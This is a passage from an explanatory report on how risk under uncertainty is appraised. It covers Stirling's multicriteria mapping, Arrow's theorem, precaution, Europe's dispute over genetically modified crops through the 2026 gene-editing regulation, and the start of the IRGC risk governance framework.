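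Missing probabilities explain only part of the spread. In an earlier comparison of 32 studies of coal power, Stirling noted which ones left out global warming. Those studies had a narrower scope, so their lower figures do not contradict the higher ones. In the matrix's terms, much of the disagreement is probably ambiguity about what to count. The studies were also published over more than a decade, during which knowledge of air pollution changed. Dropping the older and narrower ones would presumably shrink the range, but someone would have to decide which to drop.

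The evidence against the individual studies is stronger. If competent economists can reach results that differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, a margin of error of a few per cent in a single study reflects how precisely its authors followed their own assumptions. A policymaker who reads only that study has no way to know this.

### Mapping disagreement about a crop

In 1998 and 1999, Stirling and Sue Mayer tried out an alternative they called multicriteria mapping. Mayer was the director of GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about genetic modification. Unilever, a multinational food company, paid for the work. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) reported the results.

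They interviewed twelve prominent people from government, universities, industry and campaign groups about ways of growing oilseed rape. Each person started with the same six options: organic farming, integrated pest management (which combines several ways of controlling pests), conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different policies. Participants could add others, and they added 18 in total.

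The method, as the University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* describes it, continues in three steps:

1. The participant chooses the criteria for judging the options.
2. They score each option on each criterion twice, once on optimistic assumptions and once on pessimistic ones, and explain the difference.
3. They give each criterion a weight to show how much it matters to them.

The overall result for an option is the weighted average of its scores. In the invented example below, a participant scores each option from 0 to 100 on two criteria.

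| Option | Yield | Wildlife | Overall, if yield has 60% of the weight | Overall, if wildlife has 60% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 30–50 | 70–90 | 46–66 | 54–74 |
| GM | 60–80 | 20–60 | 44–72 | 36–68 |

When yield is given more weight, GM crops do better under optimistic assumptions and organic farming does slightly better under pessimistic ones. When wildlife is given more weight, organic farming does better under both. Stirling and Mayer kept each person's ranges separate so that readers could see which assumptions produced which ranking. A conventional analyst would average the scores and name a single best option.

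The real participants used 117 criteria in total. For every participant, including those from government and industry, existing regulation left some criteria unaddressed. Participants generally rated organic farming favourably, both on environmental grounds and overall, although they disagreed about it. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, which were government policy at the time, to statutory ones.

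Some entrenched positions softened when people had to give ranges. Organic farming did as well as any GM option in one biotechnology industry participant's scores. One opponent of GM crops conceded that some of them at their best might match some non-GM methods at their worst. The disagreement came partly from differences over technical facts and weights, but more from differences over what an appraisal should include.

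The researchers picked only twelve participants, all specialists from interested groups, so the results can't show what a country thinks. A different twelve might have ranked organic farming lower. The scoring also assumes that people will trade one good against another. Someone who thinks genetic modification is wrong in principle can only exclude the option or explain the objection in words. The finding about framing is more reliable than the ranking because it depends on the reasons people gave, not on how many favoured each crop. Researchers have since applied the method to obesity policy, geoengineering and groundwater in Africa, according to the reading list in the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*.

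### Advice with more than one answer

Stirling wants scientific committees to work in a similar way. They would set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and state the assumptions and values on which each one depends. He calls such advice "plural and conditional".

For the orchard insecticide, a conventional committee might declare the spray safe when used as directed. A committee giving plural and conditional advice could report that children's exposure stays within the limit if growers wait two weeks, but that three members doubt growers will wait that long in a wet summer. It could add that members who prioritise the harvest favour approval, while those who prioritise wild bees would first want a trial of predatory insects. The minister would still have to decide, and could no longer claim that the science allowed only one decision.

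Stirling cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee as a model. It sets interest rates and publishes its members' differing recommendations with their reasons. By contrast, he recalls scientific committees on toxic substances spending hours negotiating a single interpretation that hid real differences. He thinks documenting the differences might be quicker.

Civil servants told Stirling that the results of the GM mapping exercise would be "absolutely no use" for policy. But when he presented the results to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she immediately saw the value of setting out the alternatives. This is Stirling's own account of one meeting, but it suggests that ministers may tolerate disagreement better than their advisers expect.

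A related distinction is between appraisals that "close down" a decision by producing a single recommendation and those that "open up" a decision by showing how different assumptions lead to different choices. In *Opening up or closing down*, Stirling applies this distinction to public participation as well as expert analysis. A citizens' panel that must agree on one verdict can hide as much disagreement as a committee of toxicologists, while a risk assessor who publishes every sensitivity test may open up the debate without consulting anyone.

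Plural advice could let a politician pick whichever interpretation is convenient. Companies could also manufacture doubt, as tobacco firms did for decades, and demand that the report include it. Stirling admits that plural advice can be manipulated but expects it to make the pressure more visible. That is plausible when the committee publishes its reasons and can exclude interpretations that the evidence has refuted. His scheme covers only "reasonable" alternatives, so somebody still has to decide which are reasonable, and lobbyists will concentrate on that decision.

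### Does Arrow's theorem rule out a single answer?

Stirling also makes a theoretical argument in *Keep it complex*, where he writes that definitive science-based decisions under ambiguity are "a fundamental contradiction in terms". He bases this on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

The problem behind the theorem appears with only three advisers and three crops:

- The first ranks organic above conventional, and conventional above GM.
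- The second ranks conventional above GM, and GM above organic.
- The third ranks GM above organic, and organic above conventional.

By two votes to one, the group prefers organic crops to conventional, conventional to GM, and GM to organic. These preferences form a cycle, so no crop is best by majority vote.

Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He set some modest conditions for any method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. The method must work whatever rankings people hold. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which the collective ranking always follows one person's, meets all these conditions.

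The theorem supports part of what Stirling says. When people hold conflicting values, no procedure can guarantee a consistent and fair ranking in every case. Stirling's point is sound as he states it in his 2012 article, where he writes that no general form of analysis can guarantee uniquely optimal answers.

"Contradiction in terms" is too strong, because a method that sometimes fails may still work well in a given case. If all three advisers put organic first, there is a clear winner. Majority voting also avoids circles when everyone's preferences follow a single scale, such as from least to most intensive farming. Arrow's theorem also assumes that the method uses only rankings, whereas cost-benefit analysts use amounts of money, which they can usually add up to get a single answer. Doing so involves a value judgement that a pound of benefit counts equally whoever receives it. The theorem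 concerns preferences, so it doesn't affect whether scientists can establish that a spray kills bees.

Arrow's theorem also applies to public participation, since a citizens' panel that has to produce one collective ranking faces the same problem as a committee of experts. Stirling's preference for mapping disagreements is consistent with this, but the theorem gives little support to the hope that deliberation will reveal the public's will.

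### Can people put a probability on anything?

Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, deny that any case belongs in the uncertainty cell. They can find a probability by offering a choice of bets. For example, they might ask an official whether she would rather win £100 if the new insecticide harms bees, or if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 in which 30 are red. If she prefers the bag, they remove red balls until she has no preference. Her probability that the insecticide harms bees is then the share of the remaining balls that are red.

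The philosopher Dominic Roser applies this reasoning to climate policy. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he argues that policymakers almost always have subjective probabilities. Some may rest on poor evidence, but policymakers should still use them if they are the best available, so in his view Knight's distinction makes no practical difference. Roser still thinks people should follow precautionary intuitions, but he doesn't think they need to give up probabilities to do so.

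Experiments suggest that people don't reason this way. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first bag whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability explains this, because red and black in the second bag can't both be less likely than 50%. Bayesians usually reply that these people are making a mistake.

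Stirling quotes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that probabilities "do not exist". The quotation is a poor choice for Stirling's purpose because de Finetti meant that probabilities exist only as people's degrees of belief, and he helped found the view that Roser defends.

Stirling has a better reply in his 2012 article. He grants that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but says these can't be combined into one objective value. The dispute is then about whose probabilities to use. An investor can act on her own beliefs because she bears the loss, but a regulator imposes her estimate on beekeepers and growers who may hold quite different beliefs, so she has to give them reasons for preferring it.

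In practice she may not need a single number. Suppose a farming district has three possible plans, with these invented results in millions of pounds:

| Plan | If the spray does not harm bees | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spray every orchard | 10 | −8 |
| Spray half and use predatory insects in the rest | 7 | 2 |
| Use predatory insects everywhere | 3 | 3 |

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without probabilities. An official who wants the best possible result will spray everywhere, and one who wants the least bad worst case will use predatory insects everywhere. A third rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what a plan delivers and what the best plan would have delivered in the same circumstances. The greatest regret is 11 for spraying everywhere, 3 for spraying half and 7 for predatory insects alone, so an official following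 this rule will spray half.

A Bayesian would point out that each choice still implies a belief about p, the probability of harm to bees. The expected values are 10 − 18p for spraying everywhere, 7 − 5p for spraying half and 3 for using predatory insects. Spraying everywhere is best when p is below about 23%, spraying half is best between about 23% and 80%, and predatory insects are best above 80%. Two experts who put p at 30% and 70% can therefore both recommend spraying half.

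Robust decision methods build on this. Analysts at the American research institute RAND run a proposed plan through thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails, before anyone has agreed how likely those conditions are. These methods address much of what Stirling says about uncertainty, and he recommends decision rules of this kind. They help less with the other cells. If beekeepers reject money as a measure of a lost colony, the figures in the table are wrong, and if the spray turns out to damage fruit pickers' lungs, the table lacks a column for that harm.

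### Does risk analysis already cover all this?

Many risk analysts feel that Stirling criticizes a version of their field that they abandoned long ago. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Probability is one tool for describing that uncertainty, and Aven wants analysts to report how strong the knowledge behind each probability is. Under this definition, risk analysis covers most of Stirling's matrix.

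Other writers use the broad sense of risk. *The social amplification of risk framework* says that uncertainty can come from gaps in data, inadequate models and incomplete scientific understanding, and that more research may uncover new uncertainties. *The Idea of Precaution*, an ethical study of biotechnology regulation, classes precautionary decisions as a type of risk decision. Kaplan and Garrick had already used families of curves to allow for doubt about a frequency.

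The objection is right about the best theory. But Stirling is mostly criticizing what regulators do, and the energy studies he cites, with their tiny margins of error, show that good theory often fails to reach published work. He also says that the names of the cells are secondary, so he could accept Aven's vocabulary without losing much. Ambiguity would still be a problem, because an analyst using Aven's approach can report that knowledge about a crop's effect on weeds is weak, but this does not help anyone decide whether the assessment should consider a few companies' control of seed.

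### Does precaution forbid everything?

Stirling treats the precautionary principle as a reasonable response to the three cells outside risk. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. If officials must block anything that might cause serious harm, they would have to ban the new insecticide. But a ban might leave growers with an older and more poisonous spray, or with no crop, so the principle forbids the ban too, and it forbids doing nothing for the same reason. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers and ignore others. Luján and Todt cite him in *Precaution* when they observe that the principle can justify both regulating a technology and not regulating it.

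Stirling replies that precaution applies equally to every option, including inaction, and that applying it selectively is illegitimate. On its own, this concedes Sunstein's point, since a rule that counts equally against every option can't choose between them. More importantly, he argues that precaution is a process for investigating and deliberating, and was not meant to be a complete decision rule. An official following it would compare the new spray with the old one and with predatory insects, ask about claimed benefits as well as harms, and look for evidence outside the usual disciplines. Stirling therefore wants precaution to shape assessment as well as risk management, which goes further than European food law.

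Stirling adds that precautionary measures include labels, monitoring, licences and liability rules as well as bans, and that restricting one technology often helps another. Limits on nuclear power, for example, can benefit renewable energy. He calls this steering innovation rather than stopping it, although a company whose product is restricted may see little difference between the two.

Sunstein's argument refutes the view that precaution can decide a case by itself. It has little force against modest versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, which Sunstein accepts. His own narrower rule applies when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Officials could then choose the option with the least bad worst case, taking into account what they would give up by doing so.

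## Why did risk assessment not settle Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops?

In 1990, six years before the first cargoes of GM crops arrived, European governments adopted Directive 90/220 as a precaution. It required companies to get permission before growing a GM crop in the open or putting it on the market. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) report in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* that many people in industry and in the European Commission, the EU's executive, hoped the rules would also prevent public opposition. By 1999, opposition had halted approvals.

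### One crop at a time

The directive made regulators assess each crop separately. A developer moved from the greenhouse to small field trials and then to the market, using evidence from each stage to justify the next. To sell a crop, a company went through up to four steps:

1. It sent one member state a dossier on the plant, the inserted gene and the possible effects on health and the environment.
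2. If that country's experts were satisfied, they sent the dossier to the Commission, and the other member states had 60 days to object.
3. If any country objected, all of them voted. Large countries had more votes than small ones, and approval needed 62 votes out of 87.
4. If ministers failed to decide within three months, the Commission adopted its own proposal.

A crop could pass through this procedure with very little support. Bt176, a maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, makes a bacterial protein that kills a common caterpillar pest. In June 1996 only France was willing to vote for it. But ministers could overturn the Commission's proposal only if they all agreed, so France's support was enough for the proposal to stand. The Commission announced its approval that December.

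A government that still objected to an approved crop could ban it provisionally under a safeguard clause, but only if it had reasons to believe that the crop endangered health or the environment. A minister who thought GM maize was unnecessary or bad for small farms therefore had to argue that it was risky. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy invoked the clause against Bt176 maize in early 1997, although Italy soon withdrew its ban.

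### From the first cargoes to the moratorium

In March 1996 the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", had probably passed to people. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Two weeks later the European Commission authorised imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its herbicide Roundup.

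The first cargoes containing GM soya arrived in November, and the environmental group Greenpeace launched a campaign across Europe. American exporters had mixed GM beans with ordinary ones, and European law did not yet require labels. Many processed foods contain soya, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the GM beans.

Supermarkets then began to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, removed them from its own-brand products in 1998, and larger competitors followed. Manufacturers changed their recipes to keep the supermarkets as customers, and this affected farmers and traders well beyond Europe.

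The EU approved no new GM products after April 1998. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. The Commission could legally have approved crops anyway, as it had with Bt176, but it chose not to. People called the halt a "de facto" moratorium because no law imposed it.

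### What did people ask that assessors did not?

Meanwhile, Marris and colleagues asked ordinary Europeans what they thought. The Commission funded their project, PABE, which ran from September 1998 to October 1999 in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The researchers recruited 432 people into 55 groups, which held 70 two-hour sessions in total. There were groups of churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children, country dwellers and people with a scientific education.

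Recruiters did not mention genetic modification, except in Germany. Facilitators spent the first half-hour asking about changes in food and farming in general, then introduced GM crops with a short definition and some examples. The researchers had expected the groups to disagree, but they heard much the same arguments in all five countries. Most participants saw both good and bad in the technology.

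Some of their questions had no place in the approval procedure, and it answered others only in part:

| What participants asked | What Directive 90/220 provided |
|---|---|
| Why do we need GM crops, and who will benefit? | No assessment of need or benefit |
| Who decided that companies should develop them? | Nothing, since the procedure began with a company's application |
| Has anyone assessed the long-term consequences? | A risk assessment before release, but no compulsory monitoring plan for crops on sale |
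| Will the controls work in practice? | Conditions of use, with little study of whether farmers would follow them |
| Who will be responsible for unforeseen harm? | A duty on the company to report new evidence of risk, but no rules on liability |

Participants knew little about the science of gene transfer, but they knew that bees fly from field to field and that people at work do not always follow the rules. Above all, they relied on their memory of how institutions had behaved in the past. They saw BSE as typical of how regulators and companies behaved and expected the same with GM crops, whereas officials tended to think of it as an exceptional failure that had damaged public trust.

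They did not demand zero risk either. They assumed that scientists could not foresee every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted officials who claimed otherwise. They wanted labels partly so they could boycott GM food in protest, and partly so authorities could trace and withdraw a product that turned out to be harmful.

The study has weaknesses. Its leaders proposed in advance that powerlessness and bad experiences with institutions might shape people's views, and they analysed the discussions under headings that included both. This made them likely to find those themes, although at least two people in each national team analysed the transcripts independently. Discussion groups also bring out people's reasons without measuring how much each one matters. For example, a participant who asked why anyone needed GM soya might still have opposed it after hearing a good answer.

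*Biotechnology and the European public*, a paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, reported on a large European survey from November 1999. Opposition to GM food had grown, but people still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology, so most Europeans had no general objection to changing genes. They were unwilling to accept the risks where they saw no real benefit or a real moral difficulty.

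### Did the crops harm farmland wildlife?

In Britain, the government's conservation advisers worried about the insects and birds that depend on weeds for food, because farmers can kill nearly every weed around a crop that tolerates a powerful herbicide. Some European regulators had treated the herbicide as a matter for pesticide law and left this effect on wildlife out of their assessments of the crop. The British government commissioned the farm-scale evaluations to measure the effect, and industry agreed to delay commercial planting until they were finished.

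Researchers sowed about 60 fields each of beet, maize and spring oilseed rape, and split every field in two. The farmer grew a conventional variety on one half, controlling weeds as usual, and a GM variety on the other, spraying it with the herbicide it tolerated. The researchers counted weeds, seeds and insects on both halves.

The researchers published the results in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in October 2003. In GM beet and rape, the weight of weeds and the number of seeds they shed were between a third and a sixth of those in the conventional halves. Afterwards the soil held about 20% fewer weed seeds, so the effect could build up over years. But in maize, the GM halves had 82% more weeds by weight late in the season. Bees and butterflies generally did better where there were more weeds.

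The trials compared two ways of killing weeds, and the inserted gene mattered because it let farmers use a different herbicide. The maize result also owed much to atrazine, a potent herbicide that most farmers had used on the conventional halves of their fields. The EU decided to withdraw atrazine the same month the results appeared. The researchers reanalysed their data and found that without atrazine, GM maize would probably still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

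No part of any trial field was organic. The trials could show that GM beet left less food for birds than conventional beet, but not whether Britain should grow beet by either method.

Still, the evidence affected decisions. In March 2004 the government opposed growing the GM beet and rape if they were managed as in the trials, but it accepted the maize with conditions. Within weeks Bayer, the German company that owned the maize, gave up on it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

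### Britain asks the public, and the scientists

In 2003 the government also commissioned a public debate, a scientific review and an economic study. An independent board ran the debate, "GM Nation?", that summer for about £500,000. More than 600 meetings took place around the country, most of them organised locally, and about 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. Of those respondents, 54% never wanted to see GM crops in Britain, 86% were unhappy at the thought of eating GM food, and 93% believed that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did.

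Critics pointed out that the participants had selected themselves, and people who give up an evening to discuss GM crops probably have strong views about them already. Academics who evaluated the debate commissioned a survey of the wider public and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about 40% did neither. The questionnaires had therefore made the public seem much more hostile than it was, although opponents still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one.

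The board had foreseen the problem and recruited 77 people with no previous involvement, who met twice, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. At first they were more undecided than the people at the public meetings. As they learned more, they accepted that GM crops might have some benefits, particularly for medicine and poor countries, but on the whole they grew more doubtful. This counts against the expectation that information would reassure people, though 77 people are too few to settle the matter.

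The GM Science Review, which the government's chief scientific adviser David King chaired, concluded that GM foods already on sale posed a very low risk to health. Its panel thought the crops were unlikely to invade the countryside and saw the effects of herbicides on farmland wildlife as the most serious environmental question. It found no scientific case for banning all GM crops or for approving them all.

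Stirling, who sat on the panel, recalls that people described its report as "neither a red nor a green light". He believes that recording disagreements helped supporters and critics work together, since neither side had to win. The subject remained heated, and the panel's minutes documented covert attempts to damage the career of one member, whom Stirling identifies as himself.

The economic study, by the Cabinet Office's Strategy Unit, came closest to addressing the focus groups' question about need. It found that the GM crops then available offered British farmers little benefit, mainly because few consumers wanted to buy them.

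### Stricter rules and a trade ruling

The EU had meanwhile replaced its law. Directive 2001/18, which took effect in October 2002, required assessors to consider indirect, delayed and cumulative effects, including the effects of changes in farming practice. Companies had to monitor crops after approval, permission lasted at most ten years, and the public could comment on applications. Two regulations in 2003 required labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient, made companies keep records so authorities could trace GM products, and gave the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) the central role in assessment.

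These reforms addressed several of the focus groups' questions about monitoring, labels and long-term effects. They should have calmed the dispute if it was mainly about the quality of risk assessment, but governments remained divided. The Commission ended the moratorium in May 2004 by authorising imports of a GM sweetcorn, acting alone because governments had again failed to agree. In the years that followed, EFSA repeatedly found products safe, member states split over whether to authorise them, and the Commission approved them without a majority.

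The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on health measures requires governments to base restrictions on a risk assessment, but allows them to act provisionally if there is too little evidence for one. The WTO panel reported in September 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approving products. It also found against nine bans by six countries, including Austria and France. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and found no reason for the bans, so the governments could not claim that the evidence was insufficient.

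The panel's ruling depended on the kind of reason each government had given. Ministers had presented their objections in terms of risk because both European and trade law required it, but they had the weaker case on risk. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale.

### Why did the dispute continue?

The focus groups suggest that risk assessment may have failed to settle the dispute because regulators considered only harm, while people also wanted to know about need, corporate power, choice and trust. The specialists in Stirling and Mayer's mapping exercise had found similar gaps in existing regulation. The deadlock after the reforms also supports this explanation.

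Many scientists and companies blamed poor communication instead. They had some reason to, because in European surveys of the period only about a third of respondents knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. But in the PABE groups, people with a scientific education raised the same concerns as everyone else. Those groups had only 37 participants, so they are weak evidence on their own. The 77 people in the British debate who became more doubtful as they learned more are further evidence against this explanation.

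People seem to have had doubts about GM crops before the headlines, though some blamed campaigners and the press for the dispute. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed his rats. The story helped set off a long press campaign, although reviewers for the Royal Society later judged his experiment flawed. Marris and colleagues found that the arguments in their groups hardly changed between 1998 and 1999, even as the controversy grew much more intense in Britain and France.

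Campaigning better explains where those doubts became a public conflict. Participants in Catalonia raised much the same concerns as those in France, but the controversy remained fairly quiet in Spain, where farmers have grown GM maize since 1998. Americans could also have asked who needed GM soya, but for years most of them ate it without protest. Unanswered questions about need and control were evidently not enough to cause a crisis. Marris and colleagues accept this, arguing that how intense a controversy becomes depends mainly on whether people and organisations can mobilise.

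Retailers also had their own reasons to act. From 1996 two British supermarkets sold a purée made from GM tomatoes, with a clear label and a lower price, and customers bought about 1.8 million cans. GM soya was unlabelled and offered shoppers no noticeable benefit, so once one chain had removed it, the others gained little by defending it. But the purée also disappeared from sale in 1999, so a clear label and a lower price weren't enough to keep a product on the shelves once the wider controversy had spread.

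American officials tended to suspect that the moratorium was trade protection. It did hurt American maize growers, whose shipments mixed approved and unapproved varieties. But Europe kept importing very large quantities of GM soya to feed its livestock, and Swiss and German companies were among those waiting for approvals. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman offer a subtler economic explanation, that Europe's chemical companies had less to gain from GM crops because they earned so much from pesticides. That may help explain why industry did not fight harder, but it doesn't explain what people said in the focus groups.

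Framing therefore explains well what Europeans objected to and why better assessments did not satisfy them, but it explains the timing poorly. BSE, unlabelled imports, effective campaigners and nervous supermarkets turned widespread unease into a political crisis in some countries but not others.

### Were the assessments wrong?

Research has supported the health assessments of approved GM crops. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. It also compared long-term disease statistics from North America, where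 people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those from western Europe, where they had eaten little, and found no pattern that suggested harm from GM food. Such comparisons could miss a small effect, and the conclusion covers only crops that regulators had approved.

Risk assessment did less well on environmental effects. Assessors who left out herbicide use missed an effect that British trials later measured in two of the three spring crops. This was an ordinary question of risk, and regulators could have included it from the beginning. Participants who asked about monitoring and whether farmers would follow the rules also found real gaps, which the 2001 directive partly filled.

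The risk assessors were largely right about food safety but considered the effects on the countryside too narrowly. No assessment of either could have shown whether Europe needed the crops or who should control the seed. Safety was also in dispute, because many people feared for their health, as some still do. But whether they trusted a reassurance depended on who gave it, and official assurances that a food was safe carried less weight after BSE.

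### Did the opt-out admit other reasons?

In 2015 the EU stopped requiring governments to cite risk when banning the cultivation of an approved GM crop. Directive 2015/412 lets a country justify a ban on grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects. A government may argue, for example, that GM maize does not suit the country's farming. It may also cite "public policy", but only alongside another ground. The ban must be proportionate, and its grounds must not conflict with EFSA's environmental risk assessment.

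A government can also ask the company to exclude its territory, without giving a reason. Seventeen countries made such requests in 2015, as did Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies did not object. European farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, mostly in Spain.

The opt-out was a real but limited change that let governments openly give reasons they had previously had to disguise. Companies gave way so readily that governments have rarely had to defend those reasons, and nobody learned much about what a good socio-economic case against a crop would look like. The opt-out also covers only cultivation. The Commission proposed a similar one for imported GM food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected it, partly because it feared new barriers within the single market. Although the opt-out settled who could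 plant what, the conflict over EU-wide approval continued. In 2017 governments again failed to agree on two new types of maize, even though each government could now keep the crops out of its own country's fields.

### Gene-edited plants reopen the argument

Breeders can now make small, targeted changes to a plant's own DNA, or add a gene from a plant it could naturally cross with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing GMO law covered plants whose own DNA had been changed with new techniques. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the old GMO rules cover these plants until it applies on 17 July 2028.

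The regulation creates two categories. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, a plant counts as "NGT-1" if its genetic changes are few and simple enough to have come from conventional breeding. Once authorities verify this, they will treat the plant like a conventional one. Its seed bags need a label, but food made from it does not. Plants with more complex changes are "NGT-2" and stay under GMO rules, which require a risk assessment and full labelling and allow countries to ban cultivation.

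The categories depend mainly on how much a breeder has changed the DNA. But Shaw (2026), in *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation*, notes that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't be NGT-1, even if they meet the other criteria. Two plants with equally small changes may therefore face very different rules because of what the breeder wants them to do. This exclusion makes sense given the farm-scale evaluations, in which herbicide use mattered more than the gene.

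The lawmakers did less about corporate control. Shaw reports that proposals to restrict patents on the new plants failed, although applicants must disclose the relevant patents they know of. The regulation also protects farmers' right to save and replant seed. Governments can no longer use the 2015 opt-out for NGT-1 plants, because these plants no longer count as GMOs for that purpose.

Several governments refused to accept this. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position in April 2026, Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Slovakia then went to the Court of Justice. TASR's *PM Fico* reported that its prime minister, Robert Fico, said there was no evidence for the claim that people had nothing to worry about. Interia's *Nie wiemy, jaki to może mieć wpływ na ludzi* reports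 his remarks alongside the European Parliament's statement that EFSA and several national academies had found no hazards in NGT-1 plants beyond those of conventional breeding. The exchange resembled the earlier dispute over Bt176.

A coalition of eight German companies and four farming associations has made a broader case at the EU's General Court. According to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, their lawyer, Gerd Winter, argues that counting altered DNA letters is unscientific, because a small change can have a large effect. He also argues that pollen will spread the new genes into organic and conventional crops, so producers who promise GM-free food may breach contracts or lose certification. Producers could suffer these losses even if the plants were safe to eat.

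England has its own, looser rules for gene-edited crops. A campaign group, two organic farmers and a consumer challenged the lack of labelling and traceability in court. The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* reports that the High Court found in their favour because officials had misadvised the minister about his powers, so he had not properly considered stronger measures.

The European cases are at an early stage. On 23 September 2026, GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reported in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that the EU's judicial portal had listed one case from Slovakia and one from German organic breeders. Unlike member states, private claimants such as the breeders must first persuade the General Court that they have the right to sue. Neither case suspends the regulation unless the judges order it.

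## Can risk assessment and public deliberation be combined?

European regulators asked scientists whether GM crops were safe but left most of the public's other questions unanswered. Some researchers think one procedure can address both safety and those other questions. The most detailed proposal is a framework that the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) published in 2005. A team chaired by the German sociologist Ortwin Renn wrote the framework, which had an American precedent.

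### Analysis and deliberation

The precedent for combining risk assessment and public deliberation was *Understanding Risk* (1996), which the National Research Council published 13 years after its Red Book. The report describes two ways of learning about a risk. In analysis, experts use rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, people exchange views, consider evidence and try to persuade each other. Scientists already do both, since a reviewer deliberates when deciding whether to believe a surprising result.

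The committee wanted deliberation at every step, starting before anyone chose what to measure. Agencies too often asked for comments only when they had nearly finished. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository, assessors studied possible health effects. Nevadans also wanted to know about the local economy, and many thought it unfair that a state with no nuclear power plants should take the whole country's waste. A better estimate of radiation doses would not have addressed either concern.

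Early deliberation can change the analysis itself. At Hanford, a nuclear weapons site in Washington state, a broad-based working group discussing the clean-up called for different analyses depending on whether people would later farm the land. Land use matters because eating vegetables grown in contaminated soil exposes people in ways that parking a car on it does not.

The committee drew on three reasons for participation that Daniel Fiorino, an American scholar of environmental policy, set out in 1990. The normative reason is that people in a democracy should have a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not this improves the decisions. The substantive reason is that people outside the agency may know things its experts don't, such as which wells a village uses. The instrumental reason is that people are more likely to accept a decision as legitimate if they took part in it.

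These reasons can lead to different judgments of the same exercise. If residents study a proposal and reject it, an agency that wanted their acceptance will think the exercise failed, though it may have served the other two purposes well. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who work on participation in environmental governance and found that instrumental reasons and legal requirements dominated. They also noted disappointment with what participation had achieved. Some disappointment seems inevitable if officials invite people mainly to win their consent.

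The committee had little evidence for its approach. The National Research Council conceded that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success. It also warned that people who gain from delay could demand more deliberation as a way to stall.

### The IRGC framework, phase by phase

Renn's team turned the general advice into a four-phase procedure. The revised *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (IRGC, 2017) defines risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for "something that humans value". This definition is close to Aven's and can include harm to livelihoods and traditions as well as deaths.

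IRGC uses gene drives as one of its worked examples. An ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, ideally to 100%, so the gene can spread even if it gives the animal no advantage. Suppose a drive is perfect and does its carriers no harm, and the animals mate at random. If q is the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − q)². Starting from 1%, the drive would pass 90% in eight generations, while an ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%.

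Suppose a health ministry wants to release mosquitoes with a gene drive that stops them carrying malaria. (The ministry and its plan are invented.)

It begins with pre-assessment, in which officials, scientists and interested groups agree on what to study. They decide whether to count effects on wildlife as well as on health, and whether to look five years ahead or fifty. They also check which laws apply. IRGC warns against treating a wide risk as a local one. The ministry could easily make that mistake here, since it may be thinking of one district and mosquitoes cross borders.

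The second phase, appraisal, has two parts. In the risk assessment, geneticists and ecologists investigate whether the drive alters only the intended gene, whether anyone could reverse it, and what else in the ecosystem it might damage. With no past releases to learn from, they may have to work with scenarios instead of probabilities.

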